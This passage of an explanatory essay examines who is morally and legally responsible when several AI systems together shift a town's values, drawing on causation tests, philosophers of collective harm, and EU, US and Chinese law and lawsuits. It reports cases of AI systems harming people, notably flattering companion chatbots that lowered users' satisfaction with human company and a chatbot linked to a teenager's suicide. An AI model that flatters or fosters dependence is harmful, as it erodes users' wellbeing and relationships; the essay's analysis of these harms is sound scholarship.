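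Thompson thinks we accept such excuses too easily. In his view, an executive can be responsible for a mistake he didn't foresee if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, ignorance becomes a worse excuse as evidence accumulates. A developer of AI companions in 2023 had little reason to suspect that flattery affects how people see their friends. Since then, Ibrahim and colleagues have found that users of a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with human company. This small, exploratory result gives the developer a reason to check for such effects, though it doesn't make the town's loss probable.

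People who say "I had no choice" often mean they disliked their options. Aristotle's sea captain must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, but he still makes a choice. We can blame the accountancy firm if it never asked its competitors to agree on an evening limit, though not for having competitors.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes four levels at which the problem arises: no single person in a company makes every decision about a product, separate groups build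 its parts, the product depends on other people's software, and the hardware may be at fault.

In the town, the contributions come from five products that may have nothing in common except the people who use them. Good records can help within one product, and Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through reused components as a technical challenge that engineers can meet. But even perfect records of the town's systems would show only that all five products were working properly.

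Even when investigators can identify everyone's mistakes, their combined blame may be too small for the harm. Thompson observes that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, each official's error looks small beside the damage, and all the errors together may too. The gap between blame and harm could be larger in the town, where people made few mistakes.

The responsibility gap arises instead from machines that keep learning after they are sold. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how we normally divide responsibility for machines. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. The instructions give the owner control by telling him what to expect. A machine that keeps learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that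 he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this and the operator didn't command it, so Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

A responsibility gap can arise with one machine, one maker and one owner, while the problem of many hands can arise in a ministry that uses no machines. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) treats many hands as another way of describing the gap, but the two problems need different remedies. If five predictable products combine badly, their makers can coordinate, but coordination doesn't help the owner of a single machine whose behavior nobody can predict.

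Matthias's argument applies less to the town than it may seem to, because collective value change is statistical. He dismisses statistical predictions because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out an error by one of them. But the companion developer can measure whether 10,000 users become less patient with their friends on average, even though she can't predict what her app will tell a particular resident tonight. The combined effect of five systems is much harder to predict, but mainly because five companies are involved.

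### Is there really a gap?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who worry about them. Tigard is one of the doubters, and argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. In the town, for example, residents could demand an explanation from the companion developer, or ask her to change the app, even if she didn't deserve resentment.

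Peter Königs claims more modestly that if gaps do occur, we needn't be very concerned about them. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even welcomes some, because when every option is tragic, letting a machine decide can spare a person the burden of choosing. This benefit doesn't apply to the town, where nobody faced a tragic choice and the residents would have liked somebody to think about the matter.

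In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to call the death bad luck and walk away. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he took every precaution and is terribly sorry. Kiener holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Engineers, testers, regulators and users may all meet both conditions after a self-driving car crashes.

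Kiener's conditions require an obligation, which is hard to establish in the town's case. Drivers have a duty to avoid hitting people, but it is far from clear that the maker of a writing assistant has a duty to protect a town's benevolence. Without such a duty, she isn't answerable under Kiener's conditions. The residents would first have to argue that companies with this much influence over daily life should have one.

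### Five systems, three needed

Suppose benevolence declines if at least three of five systems push against it, and otherwise stays the same. All five push against it, and it declines. Which of them caused the decline?

Under the but-for test, the most common test of causation, a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Without the feed ranker, the other four systems would still have pushed benevolence down, and three are enough to make it decline. The same is true of each of the others. So none of the five passes the test, although benevolence would not have declined if all five had been absent.

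The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a better test for such cases, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS for short. The set may include only conditions that were actually present. Here is the test for the feed ranker:

1. Take the feed ranker, the writing assistant and the companion app. All three pushed, and three are enough, so this set is sufficient.
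2. Remove the feed ranker from the set. The remaining two are not enough.
3. The feed ranker is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and so a cause.

There are ten possible sets of three, and each system belongs to six of them. Every system passes.

Thompson uses Hart and Honoré's rule that an act is a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. This works for two assassins who each fire a fatal bullet. Read literally, it doesn't work for the town, because no system is sufficient alone. Kiener discusses cases where each cause is sufficient and cases where each is necessary, and the town fits neither. But his conclusion should still apply, because he requires only that a person contributed to the harm, however slightly.

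Thompson also explains why the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails. The companion developer could point to the makers of the other systems, but each of them could do the same. If we accepted the excuse from one, we would have to accept it from all, and nobody would be responsible.

The NESS test doesn't measure how much each cause matters. In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed measuring a contribution's degree of responsibility by counting how many other contributions we would have to remove before it made the difference. If that number is k, the degree is 1/(k + 1). In the town, we would have to remove two other systems, so each system's degree is 1/3. If only three systems had pushed, each system's degree would be 1.

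On this measure, adding two more contributors reduces everyone's responsibility by two thirds. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in rejecting the idea that each person bears less responsibility when more people join in. A second assassin, for example, doesn't make the first one less guilty. We can still use Chockler and Halpern's fraction to describe how close each system came to making the difference, as long as we don't treat it as a measure of guilt.

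The answer also depends on whether we count systems or companies. Suppose one company supplies the model behind the writing assistant, the companion app and the office agent. Without that company, only two systems would have pushed, and benevolence would have stayed the same. The company therefore passes the but-for test, although none of its products does on its own. A regulator with authority over all five systems might pass too, because one rule could have restrained three of them.

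The puzzle also assumes a sharp threshold. If each system lowered benevolence by a small amount, each would be a but-for cause of that part of the decline. Norms may have thresholds, because people often follow a custom once enough others do, but a slow change in what people care about doesn't have to have one. Thompson advises describing outcomes as specifically as possible, which would help here. Even if nobody can say who made the town less kind, an investigator could find that the office agents were mainly responsible for the expectation of quick replies.

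### Contributions too small to notice

Each user contributes much less than each system. A resident who asks the writing assistant to draft one letter has no noticeable effect on the town's values, even if thousands of such letters together change them.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known example of this problem. A thousand torturers each have one victim and turn a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone noticeably worse off.

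Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes no victim's pain noticeably worse, but together they cause severe pain. Most people would agree that the torturers can't defend themselves by pointing out how little each button does.

But unlike the residents, who only want a clear letter, the torturers know what the buttons do together. Parfit's conclusion is more troubling for a developer who knows how millions of small effects add up and keeps a harmful setting because each conversation seems harmless on its own.

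Shelly Kagan tried to explain such cases without appealing to sets of acts. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), he considers a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Only one customer in 25 triggers an order. A customer who doesn't know her position has a 1/25 chance of causing an order of 25 chickens, so her expected effect is one chicken. Kagan argues that the torturers' case has the same structure. If a victim who started out in mild pain ends up reporting agony, his report must have changed after some turn of the switch. Each torturer therefore risks being the one whose turn changes the report.

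The same reasoning applies to the five systems. The companion developer doesn't know what the other systems will do when she decides whether to launch her app. Her decision matters only if exactly two of the other four push.

| What the developer believes about each of the other four | Chance that her launch makes the difference |
|---|---|
| It has a 50% chance of pushing | 37.5% |
| It has a 90% chance of pushing | 4.9% |
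| It will certainly push | 0% |

Her launch has no expected effect when she is sure that everyone else will take part, which is also when the harm is certain. Kagan's approach does better if she doesn't know the threshold. Suppose that all the others will push, and that the number of systems needed to make benevolence give way is equally likely to be one, two, three, four or five. Her launch then has a 20% chance of making the difference, because it matters only if the threshold is five. That is a fifth of the expected harm, since all five systems together are sure to cause it. Real developers are usually at least this uncertain, so "it would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse in practice.

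In a reply to Kagan the same year, Julia Nefsky objected that a victim's report of pain can change even when the pain does not. Someone asked to mark where red becomes orange on a smoothly coloured strip has to draw the line somewhere, even though the colours on either side look the same. If she is right, there may be no turn that makes the pain worse, and no expected effect to calculate. Likewise, if a resident rates kindness 5 out of 6 one year and 4 the next, it doesn't follow that a particular letter or post made her less kind.

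In later work, Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference by itself, as long as the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people act that way. This gives residents a reason to write some of their own letters while the town's habits could still change. The reason weakens once a change is complete, although the same argument could then support helping to reverse it.

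### When AI agents deal with one another

AI agents lengthen the chain of causes. If the office agent and a client's agent settle on replying within a minute, we can't sensibly resent either agent. As Cooper and colleagues recount, Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The computer and the bullet both play a causal role, but neither has the kind of intentions that blame requires. Großmann therefore wants the people who deploy agents, enable their actions or give them resources to remain identifiable and accountable.

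Assigning responsibility can be difficult even inside one company. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a chain of command normally determines who bears ultimate responsibility. In a team of AI agents, the coordinating agent has authority but sees little of the other agents' reasoning, and those agents control their own steps without knowing the wider context. A human supervisor may then take the blame for a failure she couldn't have prevented. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions, depending on how the company designed its logs. Some outcomes have no single point of failure, because the behaviour appears only when the agents interact.

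Other researchers are trying to calculate responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares what happened with what would have happened if a given agent had acted differently, and accounts for what each agent can do. It also studies agents that weigh their rewards against the responsibility they may incur. The behavior of such agents would depend heavily on the formula used. In the town, a penalty based on the but-for test would be zero for each of the five systems, so none would have a reason to stop, while one based on the NESS test would apply to all five.

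*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines the responsibility gap as the set of outcomes that break a rule without any agent being counterfactually responsible. If the town had a rule against weakening benevolence, its five-system case would fall into this gap, because no system alone could have prevented the outcome. Higher-order responsibility is, roughly, responsibility for the fact that nobody is directly responsible. A regulator might have this kind of responsibility if it allowed five companies to operate without assigning anyone to watch their combined effect. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking whether higher-order responsibility closes a gap is computationally hard in general. It probably gets harder with each extra level of responsibility considered.

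Designers can't always avoid shared responsibility by changing the decision procedure. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that if agents decide one after another and each contributes meaningfully, more than one will be responsible in some cases.

These proofs require a list of agents, their possible actions and a clearly defined outcome. An engineer can supply all three for a delivery system, but nobody could for a town's benevolence over ten years. The proofs are therefore more useful for designing agents than for judging the town.

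### Duties without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her social connection model for harms like sweatshop labour. Young thinks that someone who buys a cheap shirt has a responsibility to help change the system that produces the injustice, because he takes part in it, even though he hasn't wronged the woman who sewed the shirt in the way that a cruel factory owner has. People share this responsibility, which concerns the future rather than the past, and they can meet it only by acting together.

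In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young suggests four grounds for deciding what each participant should do. We can apply them to the town:

- Power: the feed's developer can change what every resident sees, so it should do more than a single user.
- Privilege: companies that profit from the systems can better afford to change them.
- Interest: the residents have the most to gain from a kinder town, so they share responsibility even though they are also its victims.
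- Collective ability: the accountancy firms already have a trade association, which makes it easier for them to agree on an evening limit.

Martha Nussbaum objects in the book's foreword that Young lets people off too lightly. If someone has a duty to act and does nothing year after year, we should eventually be able to blame her for it. This seems right, and it strengthens the model. The companion developer may be blameless for the town's first ten years but not for the next ten, if she refuses to meet the other companies.

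Luciano Floridi's *Faultless Responsibility* (2016) concerns good or bad outcomes that arise from morally neutral interactions, which fits the town almost exactly. Floridi proposes that everyone in the network who was causally relevant should by default bear full responsibility, whatever they intended. They can then challenge this, for instance by showing that they played no part. He combines passing responsibility back through a network with strict liability, a legal rule that doesn't require fault. If people know the rule in advance, they all have a reason to watch what the network does.

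This would give the five developers a strong incentive to talk to one another, but it is hard to accept when applied to users. A widower who chats with the companion app on Sundays would start out with the same responsibility as the company that built it. Thompson gives a practical reason for doubt, arguing that incentives work less well when people are blamed for things they can't reasonably believe they are responsible for.

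We could also hold a group responsible. A company has officers and procedures for making decisions, so it can respond to criticism, pay compensation and change its behaviour. Thompson thinks we can fine or condemn a company without deciding whether it is a moral agent. He objects only if we don't also hold individuals responsible, because that would excuse everyone in the company equally.

The AI industry is harder to hold responsible because it doesn't make decisions as a single body. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of strangers can be responsible for failing to organise. Her example is a group of train passengers who watch one man attack another and could easily stop him together. The comparison is imperfect because the passengers can all see the attack, while each company sees only its own data. But if researchers published good evidence of a combined effect,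 the five companies would be in much the same position as the passengers.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies these accounts to the town. It assumes that the loss was real and that all five systems contributed.

| Account | Developers | Firms that use the systems | Users | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, using the but-for test | None, unless one company is behind three systems | None | None | Possible, if one rule would have stopped three systems |
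| Blame, using the NESS test | If they ignored warning signs | Less, if competition left them poor options | Rarely, because they couldn't have known | If they knew and had the power to act |
| Kiener's answerability | If they had a duty to guard against the loss | If they had such a duty | Rarely | If failing to act counts as causing |
| Young's shared responsibility | A large share, based on power and profit | A share, best met with their rivals | A share, based on interest | A large share, based on power |
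| Floridi's faultless responsibility | Full by default | Full by default | Full by default | Full if they were causally relevant |

The accounts differ most on users, partly because they address different questions. A resident who never suspected anything doesn't deserve blame, but she may still have reason to join her neighbours in asking for a different feed. It would be unfair to use Young's idea of shared responsibility to scold that resident. Companies could also misuse the idea by telling users to change their habits while leaving their own products unchanged.

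In practice, the accounts differ on when a developer's duties begin. If only blame counts, a developer has little responsibility until somebody shows that she should have known better. This rewards companies for not investigating. On Young's and Floridi's accounts, she has duties as soon as her system plays a part, so she can't avoid them by failing to study its effects.

The town could act before settling these disagreements. Thompson proposes giving particular people the job of watching how an organisation works and making or recommending changes before the next failure. If they neglect the job, everyone will know whom to blame. The town council could appoint a small office to survey residents' values every year, request data from the five companies, and call the companies together when several systems seem to push residents' values in the same direction.

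The overseers would need independence and inside knowledge, and Thompson warns that these can conflict. The people who know most about feed rankers have probably worked for the companies that make them, or hope to. The council would also need some power over companies based elsewhere. Overseers who can only write reports could prevent very little, and it would be unfair to blame them for the harm they couldn't prevent.

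## How does the law assign responsibility for combined effects?

Most laws assign responsibility to one company, product or service at a time. To get a court or regulator to act, the residents of the invented town would have to find a law that applies to somebody behind the five systems. They would also have to show that the law counts a loss of benevolence as a harm, and that the systems caused this harm in the sense the law requires.

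### European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to covering effects on a whole society. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The model's provider must then test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

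If one such model ran the town's writing assistant, companion app and office agent, its provider would have to consider the effects of all three. But the duty covers only risks from the provider's own models, so nobody has to assess what happens when the feed ranker and the hiring screener push in the same direction. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that these providers should always assess. The term there refers to strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, which hardly describes an assistant that slightly favours ambition.

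Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned anyone from selling or using an AI system in the EU that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A company can break this rule without intending the harm. But a feed of interesting posts isn't obviously deceptive, and a resident who has slowly become less kind may not be able to point to any one decision they would otherwise have made differently.

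The Digital Services Act of 2022 sets stricter rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, each must assess at least once a year the systemic risks from the design or use of its service. These include negative effects on civic discourse, elections and minors, and serious harm to people's mental well-being. Article 35 requires the company to reduce these risks, for example by changing its ranker. The Commission can act without first finding an injured user. These rules would cover the town's feed if it belonged to a large enough platform, but they wouldn't cover the screener or the office agent.

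The revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume either point once the claimant shows that it is likely. The court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with the product in question. If two manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from either.

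This would help a resident whose companion app and feed were both defective and together caused depression, because the directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. The directive would not help a healthy resident who has come to care less about her neighbours.

| EU rule | Who has the duty | Harm it recognises | Causal link it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | Provider of a highly capable model | Effects on health, safety, rights or society | Foreseeable risk from the model |
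| AI Act, manipulation ban | Provider or user of one system | Significant harm to a person or group | A decision people wouldn't otherwise have made |
| Digital Services Act | One very large platform or search engine | Includes effects on civic discourse and well-being | Actual or foreseeable risk from the service |
| Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer of one product | Death, injury, damaged property or data | A defect that caused the damage, sometimes presumed |

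In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had led to an AI system's output. Claimants would still have had to prove damage, so the directive wouldn't have helped the town much. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Social media on trial

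American law on these questions comes largely from lawsuits. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and at fault for not warning users. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court filings as K.G.M., said that using Instagram and YouTube from a young age had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

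Meta objected that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app. FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the defence also suggested that abuse by K.G.M.'s parents had caused her problems. But California law requires only that a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so the jury could find the companies liable without finding that they were its only cause. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies have appealed, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported in July.

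The verdict shows that a jury is willing to divide responsibility between two systems that affected the same person. However, the jurors heard weeks of evidence about one woman's life, and she had recognisable injuries.

Consumer protection law can penalize a company without identifying an injured person. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated state law 43 million times through misleading statements about privacy and content moderation on Facebook. In October, a judge set the penalty at $25 billion. The state argued that Facebook had deceived New Mexico's entire population. Meta's lawyer replied that the jury hadn't found that any New Mexican had heard the statements or been harmed by them, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. The judge thought state law warranted more than $219 billion but reduced the sum,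 according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026). Meta plans to appeal.

The penalty was for misleading people, though, so a company that described its feed honestly would face little risk under such a law, however much the feed changed its users' values.

### Public nuisance

Public nuisance suits the town better than most doctrines because it protects the public rather than individual victims. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everybody shares. Suppose a factory pollutes a stream. The pollution is a public nuisance if the fish die and nobody in the community can fish there any more, but not merely because a hundred landowners can no longer use the water on their land.

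On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance in the state. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) compares the platforms to a factory, a comparison Meta had suggested. The posts and advertisements are the factory's products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children are its pollution. Biedscheid rejected the argument that only private users were affected, because this pollution reaches families, schools, hospitals and the police.

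Meta pointed out that teenagers use other apps more. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Biedscheid accepted that other companies had contributed but held that this was no defence. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, a cause can work in combination with others, as long as it is a significant link to the harm. The but-for test is an optional part of the instruction's definition of cause, and none of the town's five systems would pass that test.

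The state's evidence also concerned a population. Zachary Ward, one of its experts, estimated that one in ten New Mexican children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media, or 21% of all the children with such a concern. Nobody can identify those children individually, but a public nuisance claim doesn't require it. The estimate covers all social media rather than Meta's platforms alone, and Ward could adjust only for other causes that the state's survey had recorded. Meta's experts said that research hadn't established that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive.

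The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. He shortened the state's proposed 15-year plan to five years and reduced most of the amounts further to reflect Meta's market share. Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, report that he also ordered monthly limits on teenagers' use of the platforms and restrictions on notifications.

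Biedscheid could hold Meta responsible for a harm that other companies also contributed to, but he couldn't order the others to change. This was partly why he wouldn't order everything the state wanted. Strict age checks for Meta alone would probably send young users to other platforms. He also left infinite scroll and autoplay alone, because he thought legislators or regulators should deal with features the whole industry uses. Requiring Meta to change them might have harmed its ability to compete and conflicted with free speech or Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

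Meta said it would appeal. More than 40 states and 1,300 school districts have brought similar claims, according to Hay and colleagues, but settlements may prevent higher courts from deciding many of them. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle a child safety suit by California and other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). Boston 25 News puts the settlement at $18 billion.

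### Companion chatbots and hiring software

Lawsuits over companion chatbots have so far concerned severe harm to particular users. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

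Some states have passed laws that apply before anyone is hurt. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules and adds breaks for minors. New York's attorney general enforces its law, while Californians who have suffered an actual injury can sue. Both laws regulate each operator separately. Neither covers a resident who has come to expect as much patience from her sister as from her companion app, or the sister herself.

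In New Mexico, Biedscheid also rejected the defence that a chatbot was safe when people used it as intended, holding that misuse was to be expected. Meta had shown in detail how teenagers got around its age checks, but said it was surprised that they didn't use its chatbots as instructed. He ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with minors.

A discrimination claim can rest on a pattern across many people, which makes discrimination law useful in cases about hiring software. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after more than a hundred employers that used its platform rejected him. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim. She treated Workday's recommendation system as a common issue even though the applicants had applied to different employers. She didn't decide whether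 the software discriminates.

Mobley's case can cover many employers because they share a supplier. If ten different screeners had the same flaw, he might need ten lawsuits. Discrimination law also protects only certain characteristics, such as age, race, sex and disability. If every screener rejected an applicant because of gaps in her employment history, she would have no claim unless the screeners disadvantaged a protected group.

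### China's rules on human-like AI

China has regulated the emotional effects of AI more directly. Five agencies issued measures on human-like AI services, and the measures took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover services that simulate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating in continuous emotional interactions. For minors, these services must not generate content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

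Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks behind the measures. In a December 2025 draft, the regulators told providers not to make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or encourage addiction. Replacing social contact is close to what worries researchers, which is a change in what people expect of one another. But a design goal is something a company intends, and the developer of the town's companion intended only to make lonely people feel better.

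The measures again regulate single services, and even for one service it can be hard to tell who is responsible. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the measures for leaving the regulated party unclear, and want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Another set of Chinese rules, issued in March 2026, covers more than companions. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it requires expert ethical review of certain high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.

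### Dividing liability among many contributors

Courts dealt with harm caused by several parties long before AI. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect all her compensation from any one of the parties responsible, which can then seek contributions from the others. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. Suppose five companies each bear 20% of the responsibility for an injury worth £100,000, and four are bankrupt. The victim can collect £100,000 from the fifth company under the first rule, but only £20,000 under the second. The first rule protects victims, but it can make a minor contributor pay everyone's share.

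Sometimes nobody knows who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a third, and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't prove which of them had fired it, so California's Supreme Court required each shooter to prove that he hadn't caused the injury or be held liable.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) extended this idea to an industry. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Sindell later developed a tumour, but she couldn't find out which of about 200 companies had made the pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES on the relevant market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved it hadn't made her mother's pills.

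Suppose three companies sold 50%, 30% and 20% of an identical drug, which injured 1,000 people, causing each £100,000 of harm. Every victim collects £50,000 from the first company, £30,000 from the second and £20,000 from the third. These amounts are wrong in each case, because only one company made each victim's pills, but the errors cancel out across all the victims. The pills were equally dangerous, so the first company probably caused about 500 of the injuries, worth £50 million, which is also the total it pays.

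They don't cancel out when AI systems do different amounts of harm. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that three systems in a city together cause £100 million of harm and a court measures market share by hours of use.

| System | Hours of use | Harm per hour | Harm caused | Payment by market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | 50 million | £0.40 | £20 million | £50 million |
| Writing assistant | 30 million | £0 | £0 | £30 million |
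| Feed ranker | 20 million | £4 | £80 million | £20 million |

The developer of the harmless writing assistant pays more than the developer of the feed ranker, which causes most of the harm. The rule also gives the feed's developer little reason to make it less harmful. Halving its harm would make the city £40 million better off but reduce the developer's payment by only £8 million. A court that measured market share by users or revenue would get different payments, and there is no obvious way to decide which would be right.

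The DES cases also differ from the town's in a more basic way. Each DES victim was harmed by a single source that couldn't be identified, so courts used market share to assign liability. The town's residents know which five systems they used but not how much each contributed, and sales figures don't measure that. If the harm arises only when several systems act together, it may not be divisible into shares.

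New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns, unlike DES pills, aren't identical and don't all create the same risk. The New Mexico ruling has a similar difficulty. Biedscheid reduced Meta's payments according to market share, although school staff had told him that Instagram caused more trouble than other platforms. If they were right, a reduction based on usage would be too large. The jury in K.G.M.'s case avoided this problem by judging the two companies' conduct directly, but it only had to compare two companies and explain one person's injuries.

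### Is a change in values a legal harm?

None of the laws above makes anyone pay because a population's values have changed. They require an injury, an unfair disadvantage, a false statement, a forbidden practice or a neglected duty. The AI Act's reference to "society as a whole" and the Digital Services Act's reference to civic discourse are broad enough for a regulator to ask about values. But these provisions create duties to manage risk, and residents can't use them to bring a legal claim because they have become less kind.

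Older laws protect a community's morals. New Mexico's nuisance statute covers anything "injurious to public health, safety, morals or welfare", and the state's courts once used nuisance law against a "house of lewdness". Biedscheid found that Meta had injured public health, safety and welfare, but he didn't rely on morals.

The European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to restrict speech to protect morals. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights accepted Britain's seizure of a schoolbook with frank advice about sex, because European countries had no uniform conception of morals. German youth protection law also goes beyond injury, covering media that could impair children's development into responsible and socially capable people. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values".

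So a government can sometimes regulate something because of its expected effect on people's values, even if no identifiable person is injured. But in all these cases, officials compare conduct or content with a standard they already hold. They don't measure whether a population has changed, and they would have no obvious standard for judging a town that has come to value achievement more and benevolence less.

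### The case against making it one

A law against changing people's values would need an official view of which values they should have. If it protected whatever values people already held, campaigners against slavery would have broken it. If it protected only good values, the government would decide which ones were good and could use the law against its critics. China's rules show that this risk is realistic.

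In the 1980s, Indianapolis passed a law of this kind, which allowed women to sue over pornography that portrayed their subordination. In *American Booksellers v. Hudnut* (1985), a federal appeals court accepted the city's premise that such material tends to perpetuate women's subordination, but struck the law down, reasoning that speech has this power because it changes how people think, and that the government may not decide which views are allowed. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that ranking and removing posts can also be protected expression, though it left open how far this applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour.

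Autonomy also provides an argument against treating value change as a legal harm. Adults are entitled to change their minds, choose a companion app over a club, or decide that they have been too self-sacrificing. A court that called these changes harm would be telling them that their present values are a kind of injury. Developers who feared such claims might also build systems that avoid every serious subject, leaving users with less to think about.

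But autonomy is also a reason to protect people from hidden manipulation. A law can forbid deception, or require a company to disclose what its assistant alters, without saying which values people should end up with. This would cover some illegitimate ways of changing values and leave the rest open to debate. It wouldn't cover what happened in the town, because nobody there deceived anyone. The objections seem decisive against damages for changed values, but much weaker against a duty to find out what is happening.

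### Shared monitoring and shared funds

Environmental law offers a model for a legal duty based on the total effect instead of each contribution. Under the US Clean Water Act, states must calculate how much of a pollutant an impaired river can take and divide that amount among the sources, even if no single source caused the harm on its own. There is no accepted measure of total change in people's values, though, and a legal limit on a value such as ambition would be absurd. Regulators could adopt the Act's approach of measuring combined effects without setting a limit on them.

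The US Food and Drug Administration imposes such a duty on makers of opioid painkillers, who must take part in a shared safety programme. They jointly fund training for doctors and report on how well the programme works, so the regulator doesn't first have to decide whose pills did the most damage.

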